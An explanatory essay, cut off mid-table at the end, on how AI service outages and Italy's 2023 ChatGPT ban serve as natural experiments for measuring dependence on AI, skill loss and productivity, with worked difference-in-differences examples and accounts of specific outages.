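# AI service outages as evidence of human and organisational dependence

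## What losing a tool can and cannot show

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code and other material on request. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People use these systems to write, program, look things up and answer customers. The systems run in data centres rather than on users' own computers, so a single fault can stop work in many places at once. An outage is a period when a service is unavailable or returns errors to many of its users. Researchers in economics, education and human-computer interaction have started to treat outages as evidence of dependence, because how much work suffers when AI is unavailable is one measure of how far people and organisations depend on it.

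On 29 September 2026, requests to Claude began to fail at 14:00 UTC. The first fault ended at 14:36, according to Anthropic's running log of the incident, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). A second fault then kept many users from signing in or starting a new chat, and Anthropic asked anyone still signed in not to sign out. Most services were back by 14:59. An office that drafts its letters with Claude would have had to work some other way for about an hour, without notice. The number of letters it produced in that hour would be real evidence of its dependence on AI, but weaker evidence than it might seem.

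### Why researchers value sudden loss

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can give a misleading picture of what AI does for them, because people choose whether and when to use it. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, describe two forms of this problem for Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Engineers who use it heavily may differ from those who don't, and an engineer's weeks of heavy use may just be busy weeks, in which more of everything gets done. They had 43 weeks of data on 16,223 engineers at Microsoft, where all three of them work. They accounted for lasting differences in skill and role by comparing each engineer's weeks only with that same engineer's other weeks. Busy weeks were harder to account for, and they had to add records of coding time and browser time, then run seven further checks against other explanations.

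Nobody chooses when an outage happens, which makes it a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes conditions for some people and not others, so that its effect can be estimated. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a study of software developers during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, argues that sudden loss is better evidence than gradual adoption. Adoption tends to correlate with skill, motivation and the demands of a project. People also adopt a tool at different times, so an average over all users mixes those who have felt its effects for a year with those who started last week, whereas a sudden loss reaches everyone it affects on the same day.

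Even so, an outage interrupts only people who had chosen to use the tool, so their losses are a poor guide to what would happen to colleagues who considered it and declined.

### One worker, three quantities

A hypothetical support worker resolves 10 cases a day with an AI assistant. When the assistant fails for a day, the worker resolves 6. Comparable colleagues who never adopted it resolve 7.5 a day.

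| Quantity | Meaning | Cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted performance | How well someone does the task with the tool available | 10 |
| Unaided performance | How well the same person does it without the tool | 6 |
| Non-user baseline | How well a comparable person who never adopted the tool does it | 7.5 |

Losing the assistant reduces this worker's output from 10 cases to 6, an immediate loss of 4. Someone who never had AI handles 7.5 cases, so 1.5 of the 4 lost cases may reflect lost skill. The other 2.5 are what the assistant adds over never having adopted it (10 − 7.5).

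The outage shows only that the worker resolves 10 cases a day with the assistant and 6 without it. If non-users resolved more than 6 a day, the worker would have lost skill relative to them. If they resolved 6, the worker would have lost none, and if they resolved 5, the worker would have become better at the job, perhaps from reading the assistant's answers. The office's records for the day of the outage would be the same in all three cases.

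Ordinary working days are even less informative. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) describes two hypothetical AI users who behave identically today, one a recent adopter with years of independent practice, the other a long-time user who has lost the skill. An outage would distinguish them, since the first would cope much better, but it would not establish whether the second had lost the skill or had never had it. That difference matters because deskilling means a fall in unaided performance caused by using the tool, as distinct from the loss of the tool's help. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, limits its definition to the atrophy of a skill that the learner previously had.

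So the 1.5 cases are only a possible skill loss, since the weaker workers may have been the first to adopt the assistant. The worker's own score from before adoption would help most here. A score of 7.5 would make deskilling look likely, while a score of 6 would mean the worker's performance had not changed. An experiment can avoid the problem by including a baseline of non-users from the start. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) did this with arithmetic and reading tasks, and found that people who had AI and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who never had it.

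Outages can still help researchers study skill when someone records what happens afterwards. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) matched each question in the programming homework of 113 students to OpenAI's public list of ChatGPT outages. If a student worked on a question from 9 to 11 and ChatGPT was down from 9.30 to 10, that question counted thirty minutes of outage. The outages served as what economists call an instrument, an outside event that changes how much students use ChatGPT and affects their grades in no other way. The researchers could not see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each student's code resembled ChatGPT's solution. They estimated that handing in code identical to ChatGPT's did not significantly change the grade on that question but lowered the grade on every later question by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1.

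That is evidence about learning, which a count during the outage could not provide. It does not cleanly measure unaided skill, because students could also use ChatGPT on the later questions and the researchers could only adjust for that statistically. In a laboratory experiment with 107 students, the researchers gave ChatGPT to some at random and found no significant effect on learning. However, the laboratory's computers had accidentally blocked copying and pasting, which may have reduced ChatGPT use.

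### Difference-in-differences

Even the immediate loss needs careful interpretation, because the worker's 6 cases might partly reflect other conditions that day, such as a run of hard cases or half the team being off with flu. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

Suppose a firm has two offices with different AI assistants, and on Tuesday the assistant in the North office fails.

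| Office | Cases on Monday | Cases on Tuesday | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (assistant failed) | 200 | 140 | −60 |
| South (assistant worked) | 160 | 150 | −10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −50 |

North resolved 60 fewer cases on Tuesday, but South resolved 10 fewer with its assistant running normally. Something other than the outage therefore slowed both offices, and the outage itself accounts for an estimated 50 of North's lost cases. South is the smaller office, but that does not matter. The best-known use of this method is Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) describes. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared the change in fast-food employment there with the change in Pennsylvania, which they used to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the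 increase.

Everything rests on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives the formal version. Write Y₀ and Y₁ for output before and during the event, a superscript 0 for what output would have been had the event not happened, and A for the group (1 if affected, 0 if not). Parallel trends then means

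E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰),

or in words, the change to expect without an outage is the same whichever group one looks at. Given that, the average effect on the affected group is

E(Y₁ − Y₀ | A = 1) − E(Y₁ − Y₀ | A = 0),

which for the two offices is −60 − (−10) = −50. If North's senior staff spend every Tuesday in training, and North would have dropped by 30 cases anyway, the true cost of the outage is 30 and the method has overstated it. Nobody can observe North's Tuesday with a working assistant, so nobody can check the assumption directly. Researchers can look at whether the two offices moved together in earlier weeks, which helps but proves nothing about this one.

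The formal account has two further conditions. The affected group must not have changed its behaviour in advance, which is more likely to hold for an unannounced outage than for a ban people expected. The outage or ban must also leave the other group unaffected. If North's callers give up and ring South, South gets more calls than on an ordinary Tuesday and is no longer a sound comparison.

Sometimes no unaffected group exists. On 4 October 2021, Meta's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down worldwide for about six hours. In *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, Valet (2026) used minute-by-minute records of device use for some 14,000 people in the United States and Spain. Because all of them were Meta users, he compared their device use during the outage with their own use at the same time of day and on the same day of the week in the four weeks before and the week after. This assumes that,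 without the outage, 4 October would have been a normal Monday.

None of this shows how people who don't use AI would perform, because South's staff use it too. A well-chosen comparison group gives a better estimate of the immediate loss, but it does not help measure any effect of AI use on skill.

### Threats to inference

Some outages happen because people are busy. *A Causal Inference Approach to Measure the Vulnerability of Urban Metro Systems* (2020) warns that disruptions on underground railways can be non-random, and that ignoring this biases estimates of their impact. An AI service that fails under heavy demand presents the same problem. Suppose the invented worker would have resolved 12 cases on a hectic day but resolves 6 because the assistant is down. Compared with an ordinary day's 10 cases, the loss appears to be 4, but it is really 6. The cause of an outage therefore matters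 to anyone using it as evidence. Meta's 2021 outage, for example, began with a faulty command during routine maintenance, unrelated to what users were doing.

Substitution, which means switching to another tool during an outage, hides part of the dependence on the kind of tool that failed. In Valet's data, people who already used rival services moved their time to them at roughly ten times the rate of people who had relied on Meta alone. A worker with a second chatbot open may barely notice that the first has stopped. Her reaction measures her dependence on one brand, so a researcher can't conclude from it that she doesn't need AI. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages, which is unusual, as Walker noted during the outages in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026),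 public information did not confirm a common cause. A failure of several services at the same time is a correlated failure, whether it comes from a shared cause or from the users of one service overloading another. Losses during a correlated failure come closer to measuring dependence on chatbots in general, because users have fewer alternatives to switch to.

People also put work off during an outage, so counting only that day's output can overstate the loss. If a worker who normally resolves 10 cases a day resolves 6 on the day of the outage and 12 the day after, the shortfall over the two days is 2 cases, not 4. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. One participant admitted to postponing tasks until the study was over. She also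 stopped polishing her English emails to her professor, and a count of emails sent would have understated the loss by missing this drop in quality.

Changing methods can slow people down even if they have lost no skill. Someone who has barely used a search engine for a year needs time to remember which keywords work and where the old templates are, while a colleague who never had the assistant does not. If the invented worker climbed from 6 cases to 7 by the end of a week without AI, only 0.5 of the 1.5 missing cases would still look like lost skill. The diarists found search engines laborious and misjudged how long tasks would take. Oh and colleagues interpret these difficulties as signs that people had rearranged their work around AI, not that their skills had degraded. But all ten participants said that chatbots had hindered them in learning or keeping skills. The study can't settle which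 interpretation is right because it relies on ten people's own accounts.

Most outages end before anyone has adapted. During the first three hours of the Meta outage, Valet's American panel showed no net shift of time to other services on the device, but in the second three hours it did. People presumably expected Facebook back at any moment and saw little point in setting up something new. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026), a study of share trading, pools 21 full ChatGPT outages, which gives a more precise estimate of what happens in a short interruption but little evidence about a long one.

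An interruption can also teach people something. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) found in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* that a strike on the London Underground pushed commuters onto new routes, and that some of the changes lasted because many people had not been taking their best route. For four weeks after the Meta outage, the heaviest users' share of time on Meta kept falling relative to that of light users. The days after an outage may therefore not reflect normal behaviour, which is a minor problem for Valet's baseline because it includes the following week.

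### Three things that people call dependence

In everyday talk, "dependent on AI" can mean that someone uses it all the time, that they can't get their work done without it, or that they have lost the ability to do the work themselves. One of these can easily be true without the others. A writer may run a spellchecker on every page and lose almost nothing when it breaks. An accountant may open a tax program only once a year but be stuck without it because they never learned to do the calculation by hand.

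Dependence here means how much a person's or organisation's results suffer when a tool is taken away. Frequency of use is a weak measure of it. Oh and colleagues recorded how often ten participants used chatbots and gave them a questionnaire, scored from 6 to 36, about relying on chatbots to get things done. A content creator who used chatbots more than 20 times a day had the lowest score, 16, while an English teacher who used them 6 to 10 times a day scored 26. The sample is tiny and the scores are self-reported, but ranking these two by usage logs alone would have wrongly made the content creator the more dependent.

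Frequent use of AI does not by itself show whether people have lost skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received prompts to think about what they were handing over to the AI. On a later test without AI, they performed about as well as people who had never had it. How much skill people lose in real jobs remains uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), reviewing the evidence in July 2026, judged that people are often more capable when working with AI, and that the field evidence that they become less capable on their own was thin and contested.

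High dependence need not be harmful. The invented worker loses 4 cases on each day without the assistant but handles 2.5 more than a non-user on each day with it. If p is the share of days on which the assistant is down, the worker averages 10 − 4p cases a day, which stays above the non-user's 7.5 until p reaches 0.625. The assistant would have to fail on more than five working days in eight before the worker would have done better never to adopt it, and commercial services fail far less often than that.

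Averages are misleading, however, when a bad day can't be made up later. If the cases are emergency calls and the office must handle at least 7 per person every day, the non-user can cope with an outage but the AI user cannot, whatever the yearly total. The office then needs fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills, procedures and alternative systems that can keep work going when the usual system fails. A hospital, for example, depends almost completely on electricity, so it keeps generators in case the supply fails.

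Loss of skill reduces fallback capacity. An office that plans to work by hand during an outage relies on its staff's unaided performance. If that falls from 7.5 cases a day to 6 over a few years of AI use while output with AI stays at 10, the manager has no reason to suspect that the plan has stopped working.

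## Chatbot and API outages from 2023 to 2026

How often an office has to rely on its staff's own skills depends partly on how reliable its AI supplier is. In early September 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had been available 99.64% of the time over the previous 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for the Claude website. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* converts these percentages into roughly 8 and 13 hours without service. Many firms use Claude through its API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model. In the 90 days to late April, the API was available only about 99.05% of the time. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centres, equated this to roughly 20 hours of disruption and judged it substandard for business software.

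These figures are averages over all customers and models, so they can obscure a serious outage on a single day. OpenAI's September figure for its own API, 99.94%, is equivalent to 78 minutes of downtime in 90 days. But OpenAI (2026) reports that on 23 July, one of those 90 days, some API users had intermittent errors for nearly seven hours. OpenAI's coding tool Codex had a figure of 100% for the same 90 days, although the July failure disrupted it too.

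Adding up incidents makes the services look much less reliable. IsDown's *LLM Providers Status Report December 2025* lists 22 incidents at OpenAI and 20 at Anthropic in a single month, totalling more than 180 hours for each company, or about a quarter of the month. But a company may open an incident because one of its several models is returning errors, and keep it open while engineers check whether a fix holds. Google and xAI, the developer of Grok, listed no incidents that month, which probably reflects what they choose to publish more than how reliable they are.

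### Why services fail

The companies involved provide the fullest accounts of individual failures. OpenAI has published several, including *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). Cloudflare (2025) explained a failure of its network, which carries traffic for many websites. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's record of the main Claude outage of early 2026.

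| Date | What failed | How long | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | All OpenAI services | 4 h 22 min | OpenAI |
| 26 December 2024 | ChatGPT, the video tool Sora, parts of the API | About 9½ h for ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| 10 June 2025 | Some requests to ChatGPT and the API | 15 h 24 min | OpenAI |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare's network | 3 h 10 min, with after-effects for 2½ h more | Cloudflare |
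| 2 March 2026 | Claude, mainly logging in | About 4 h | IsDown |
| 2 June 2026 | Some requests to Codex, ChatGPT and the API | About 2¼ h | OpenAI |
| 23 July 2026 | Some requests to ChatGPT, Codex and the API | 6 h 42 min | OpenAI |
| 25 July 2026 | Some requests to ChatGPT, Codex and the API | 51 min, then 34 min | OpenAI |

Several of these failures began with routine maintenance or an attempted improvement. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's engineers installed a monitoring tool on the hundreds of server clusters that run its products. The tool made thousands of servers send heavy requests at once to Kubernetes, the software that manages the clusters, and overloaded it. Servers could then no longer look up one another's addresses. The tool had worked on a test cluster because the overload occurred only in large clusters. Stored addresses kept the servers working for about 20 minutes, so the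 installation was well under way before anything visibly broke. The engineers knew the cause by 3:16 pm Pacific time, the minute customers began to notice. But they needed the overloaded Kubernetes system to remove the tool, and the first cluster recovered 80 minutes later.

OpenAI promised to build an emergency way into that system. In June 2025, an automatic operating system update disconnected a large number of its servers from the network. OpenAI also lacked emergency tools for reconnecting them, and it acknowledged that this had prolonged the recovery.

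The June failure lasted about 15 hours but was only partial. Errors peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API, so even at the worst point roughly two in three ChatGPT requests succeeded. If each attempt failed independently, only about 4% of people would have failed three times in a row (0.35³). Real failures are unlikely to be that independent, since a broken server may keep failing the same user. Still, most people could have got an answer by trying again. A researcher who treated 10 June as 15 hours without ChatGPT would therefore find that people coped surprisingly well, and might conclude that they hardly depended on it.

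AI services can go down when nothing is wrong with the AI, as happened when Cloudflare failed on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare regularly sends its servers a file that helps them tell human visitors from automated ones. That day, a change to a database filled the file with duplicate entries. The file normally had about 60 entries, but now it had more than the 200 that the servers' software could accept, so the software crashed. The database produced a new file every five minutes. Some files were good and others bad, so the network kept recovering and failing, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. The Day After AI's *Cloudflare Outage* names ChatGPT and Claude among the services that users could not reach.

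OpenAI's long outage of 23 July 2026 also started at a supplier, whose maintenance system wrongly removed network routes. After the supplier fixed this, its automatic defences against attacks began to block legitimate traffic. Two days later, OpenAI's engineers withdrew a faulty configuration of their own, but an automated system reinstalled it. Luke Kehoe, an analyst at the internet-measurement company Ookla, argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) that firms using AI take on the cloud companies' risks as well as the AI provider's own.

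Faults like these have little to do with how busy users are, but it is less clear whether that was true of Claude's failure on 2 March 2026. Most people who reported trouble could not log in, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026). The news site gmt8press quoted Anthropic as saying that it had faced "unprecedented demand" over the previous week, but Anthropic did not say in that statement that demand had caused the failure. If it did, a comparison with an ordinary week would understate the loss.

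It is also hard to say how many outages there were, since a researcher could reasonably count one or four. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) covers a fault in one model from 14:35 to 15:50 UTC that day. The company logged another from 16:50 to 17:55, and its *Elevated errors in claude.ai, cowork, platform, claude code* (2026) opens at 03:15 the next morning.

The length of a single outage can be uncertain. OpenAI dates full recovery from the June 2025 failure to 22:00 UTC on 10 June. Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025) records that Prepr, a software firm that builds OpenAI's models into its product, kept its own notice open until 08:24 the next day. Prepr's features may have recovered slowly, or its staff may have gone home before closing the notice. Either way, all the failures in the table ended within a day, whereas Italy's ban lasted four weeks.

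### Ookla's count of bad days

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report trouble with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the main results of Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. The reports covered ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as well as the cloud services Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Ookla counted a day of severe disruption whenever a service drew more than ten times its median daily number of reports. The four AI services had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

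Measured by user reports, Claude had severe disruption on 43% of the days in that quarter. Anthropic's own availability figure for roughly the same months implies about 20 hours of trouble in total. The two figures can both be right, because user reports measure the trouble people noticed and reported, not downtime. A fault of the same size produces more reports once a service has more users.

Ookla's threshold adds to the problem for a service that grew as fast as Claude. Claude drew almost no reports for about the first 195 of the 471 days, until wider adoption brought a steady flow in mid-July 2025. The median is the 236th-lowest day, so if every early day was quieter than every later one, it falls on about the 41st-quietest of the 276 later days. Suppose that day had 30 reports, and that by March 2026 an ordinary day had 150. A day with 301 reports, just over ten times the median, would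 then count as severe, although it had only about twice the usual number.

ChatGPT was popular throughout, so its threshold for a severe day was presumably much higher. It had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI service, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, but only two severe days in the first quarter of 2026. The number of severe days is therefore a poor guide to which service failed more. It is better evidence that more Americans were noticing problems with AI.

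Growth is probably only part of the explanation for Claude. Its API's availability had risen from 99.05% to 99.5% by September, which suggests that early 2026 really was a bad period. For ChatGPT, the median number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, which Ookla reads as a sign of improving reliability.

The Cloudflare failure also disrupted Downdetector, according to IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and Explorer* (2025), so user reports may be missing for the day of one of the best-documented correlated failures.

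### 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September, US time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, reconstructed the timeline from the companies' incident records and outside monitoring. The table combines his times with those reported by Xinhua and Notebookcheck, all in UTC.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
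|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix applied 15:17, incident closed 16:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | Google confirmed no outage |

Ticong (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three confirmed failures overlapped for 93 minutes, from the start of ChatGPT's trouble to the end of Claude's. If ChatGPT was working again as soon as OpenAI applied its fix, the overlap was only 34 minutes. The true figure may lie in between, since services often recover gradually and OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors.

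ChatGPT drew the most user reports, although Grok was down longest. Notebookcheck found that reports for ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 in the United States, compared with about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. Gemini drew around 500. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, noted that Google never declared an outage despite the spike in reports. Some of these users may have been mistaken, but outside monitoring detected failed requests to Gemini's API for about half an hour.

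Notebookcheck also found that reports on Downdetector had risen before the companies posted their notices. OpenAI's routing error began at 14:43, but the company posted the notice on its status page at 14:58. A researcher who relied on the notice would have counted the first 15 minutes of the failure as normal service.

No company has confirmed a link between the failures, but a shared cause is plausible for Claude and Grok. Their main incidents began four minutes apart, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reported that Anthropic has a deal to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. But SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and Anthropic did not say which infrastructure had failed. One Claude model had also returned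 errors for 19 minutes earlier that morning, before any recorded problems with Grok.

The evidence for a common cause is weaker. Much of the coverage blamed an incident in a Microsoft Azure region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no such incident in Microsoft's public record. Tauschek found no broad outage at Amazon, Microsoft or Cloudflare that would explain that morning's disruptions.

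The other possibility is that one failure led to the next. When Claude goes down, some users switch to ChatGPT. Software can also automatically retry a failed request or send it to another provider, and a program that tries five times turns one request into five. This extra traffic can overload a service that was working normally. ITPro reported speculation that users of Grok and Claude had overwhelmed ChatGPT in this way.

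ChatGPT failed more than an hour after Claude and Grok, so users leaving those services could have overloaded it. But if user reports are even a rough guide, ChatGPT had far more users than the other two together, and the new arrivals would have added comparatively little to its load unless automatic retries multiplied it. Gemini is a better candidate for this kind of overload. Its half-hour of trouble falls almost exactly within the 34 minutes between the start of ChatGPT's routing error and the fix, when a very large number of people were looking for another service. However, a brief fault common to Gemini and ChatGPT would look the same from outside. Google has not published whether requests to Gemini surged before its errors began, which is the information needed to tell the two explanations apart.

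When several services fail together, the cause matters for measuring dependence. A shared cause takes away several tools at once for a reason unrelated to users' behaviour. If the second service fails because users of the first overloaded it, the failure is evidence that people switched in large numbers. It also means that a backup supplier may fail when many other users have chosen the same one.

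Overlapping failures had happened before. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes a morning in June 2024 when ChatGPT was down for nearly three hours and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had shorter failures. Its explanation of a common cause is also speculation. The common cause is much clearer in the Cloudflare failure because Cloudflare documented the fault.

### What public reactions can show

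Outages prompt many posts from people who can't work, or who joke that they can't. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), a working paper, studies Reddit discussions of the ChatGPT outage of December 2024. It uses netnography, a close reading of an online community modelled on anthropological fieldwork. The paper reports frustration, humour, anxiety and various ways of coping, and sorts people's reliance on ChatGPT into emotional attachment, practical need and changed habits of thought.

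The Reddit posts are useful for learning what kinds of reaction exist and what a survey might ask about. The paper calls the outage a natural experiment, but the posts alone don't provide the comparison needed to make such an experiment informative. They don't show how much work the writers normally did, how much they did that day, or what similar people who had never used ChatGPT did.

The best-known figure from an outage has even less evidence behind it. When Claude failed on 24 February 2026, the startup founder Yuchen Jin posted that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, but nobody had measured it. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop" In Silicon Valley* presents the figure as a claim in its headline but describes it as a joke in the text. The figure is also not believable, because even if every Claude user had stopped work, output could have fallen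 by 90% only if those users normally produced 90% of it.

Jin added that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. This is a first-hand report of how often he used AI, but he might still have been able to write code that afternoon, only more slowly. Another user quoted in the article felt that they were forgetting how to code while getting better at planning and design, and a third told everyone to adapt.

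Claims about workers in general often come from people with something to sell. *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* (Manraj, 2025) cites Dev Nag, who runs an AI customer-service company, as saying that around 70% of the users affected by the June 2025 failure were on free accounts, often without their employer's knowledge, and that many permanently added a second chatbot that day. He may be right, but the article gives no data for either claim. It also gives the length of the outage variously as 10 hours, more than a day and 34 hours. It reports 500,000 Google searches about OpenAI's status, which shows that many people noticed the outage but not that their work suffered.

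Journalists then select from what people post. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*, Miller (2026) quoted four posts from 3 September and concluded that too many people had stopped using their brains. Three contained only questions about what was going on or speculation about the cause. In the fourth, the writer said that people had stopped thinking for themselves, but the post described other people's panic, not the writer's own work.

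The people missing from these accounts are mostly those who had little to say. Someone who switched to Gemini and carried on, wrote the letter by hand or went to lunch early has no reason to post about it. People who were asleep are also missing, which matters for outages like the one in the early hours of 25 July 2026, California time. The University of Iowa's IT department said in a notice about trouble at Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini that it had seen no direct effect on campus users. But help desk staff hear only from people who ask for help, so this is weak evidence that nobody was affected.

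Some of the people most affected may also be missing. A nurse or call-centre worker may not be free to complain publicly about a work tool, and anyone using a chatbot against company policy has good reason to keep quiet. In June 2025, Prepr's customers would have seen a Prepr feature stop working, and some may never have known that OpenAI was involved.

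## Italy's ChatGPT ban and software developers

Software developers leave a better record of losing a tool than people who post about an outage. Many of them work in public on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, which logs the time of each change and the account that made it. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023, so researchers could compare how Italian developers' work changed with the work of developers in nearby countries who never lost access. Of two teams that did this, one found that inexperienced developers got less done without ChatGPT, and the other found that they got more done.

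### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, arguing that the company had no legal basis for collecting it in bulk to train its models. The regulator gave no advance warning, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI blocked Italian users on Friday 31 March, and the block lasted until 28 April (*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, 2024). By then OpenAI had added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

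For Italian programmers, Monday 3 April was much like an outage. ChatGPT had worked the week before and was now unavailable, for a reason unrelated to their workload. But unlike in most outages, nobody expected it back within hours, so programmers had more reason to find another way to work. The ban was also national news, and managers and investors could take it as a sign of stricter rules to come.

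Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that at the time only completed code as a developer typed. Its chat version did not arrive until December 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, state that two other chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, also remained accessible. This looks like a mistake, since Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024.

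The easiest way round the ban was a VPN (virtual private network), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that the ban raised Italian search interest in VPNs by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on 3 April, and by an average of 21 points over that working week. They also found that use of Tor "bridges" rose by about 9%. Tor is free software that hides where a user is connecting from, and bridges are unlisted entry points to it that are harder to block.

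These figures cover all Italian internet users, and nobody knows how many developers were among them. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that many open-source programmers work independently, so they face fewer restrictions on VPNs than employees on a company network. Any developer who got round the ban still counts in the data as having lost ChatGPT, which makes the measured effect of losing it too small.

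### The first four working days

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published a first version of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while the ban was still in force. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days. They measured output by counting releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. The developers published a release on about 2.4% of days, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, so the result depends heavily on what is counted.

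Research on AI coding tools generally has this problem. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the studies they reviewed, although each study typically uses only five.

The 2024 version replaced the first and has a much larger sample, 36,358 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compares Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban (27 to 30 March) with the same days of the week after (3 to 6 April), ending before Good Friday. The main outcome is whether a user produced anything on a given day. That could be a commit (a saved change to the code), a release, or the closing of an issue (a reported bug or task) or of a pull request (a proposed change that a project can accept or reject). Users produced something on 23.1% of days.

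Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate a form of difference-in-differences:

Y_it = βD_it + α_i + λ_t + γ_dow + σ_d × t + ε_it

Y_it is 1 if user i produced something on day t and 0 if not. D_it is 1 for Italian users on the four days after the ban and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect to be estimated. α_i removes lasting differences between users, such as skill, λ_t removes whatever affected everyone on a particular day, and γ_dow removes the usual weekly pattern. σ_d × t lets Italy and the comparison countries each follow their own straight-line trend, and ε_it is the remaining variation.

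Losing ChatGPT had no detectable effect on whether developers as a whole produced anything (β = 0.62 percentage points, 95% interval about −0.9 to +2.1). The only significant change was that Italians became 0.45 percentage points less likely to close an issue on a given day, a fall of almost a third relative to the average of 1.42%.

That result is fragile. When Kreitmeir and Raschky leave out the separate trends, estimated from only eight days of data, the fall shrinks from 0.45 points to 0.05. Experienced developers still closed fewer issues in that version, but less experienced developers closed more, which offset the decrease.

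Surprisingly, developers whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky call less experienced, produced more without ChatGPT. The share of days on which they produced something rose by 1.93 percentage points from an average of 23.4%, and their score for accepted code rose by 1.18 points from an average of 2.58%. The rise in accepted code easily survives a correction for testing many outcomes at once, but the rise in output does not.

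Kreitmeir and Raschky treat accepted code as a sign of quality. Their score is the share of a user's closed pull requests that the project accepted, but it is zero on days when none closed. Its average of 2.58% is almost the same as the share of days on which these developers had any code accepted, 2.65%. A higher score therefore mostly means that they had code accepted on more days, and some of that code may date from before the ban.

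A rise in output would mean that depending on ChatGPT had made these developers less productive. Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code and beginners struggled to notice. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also say that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

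Another possibility is that these developers worked longer. The time between their first and last recorded actions of the day grew by about eight minutes, from an average of 51 minutes. This could be because they produced something on more days or because the same work took longer.

### Four months of data

Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They matched Italian developers with similar ones in the other two countries and counted each developer's weekly activity. They used a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts and gives results as percentage changes. It adjusts for lasting differences between users, anything that affected all three countries in the same week, and the number of working days in each country.

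| Outcome, compared with before the ban | During the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
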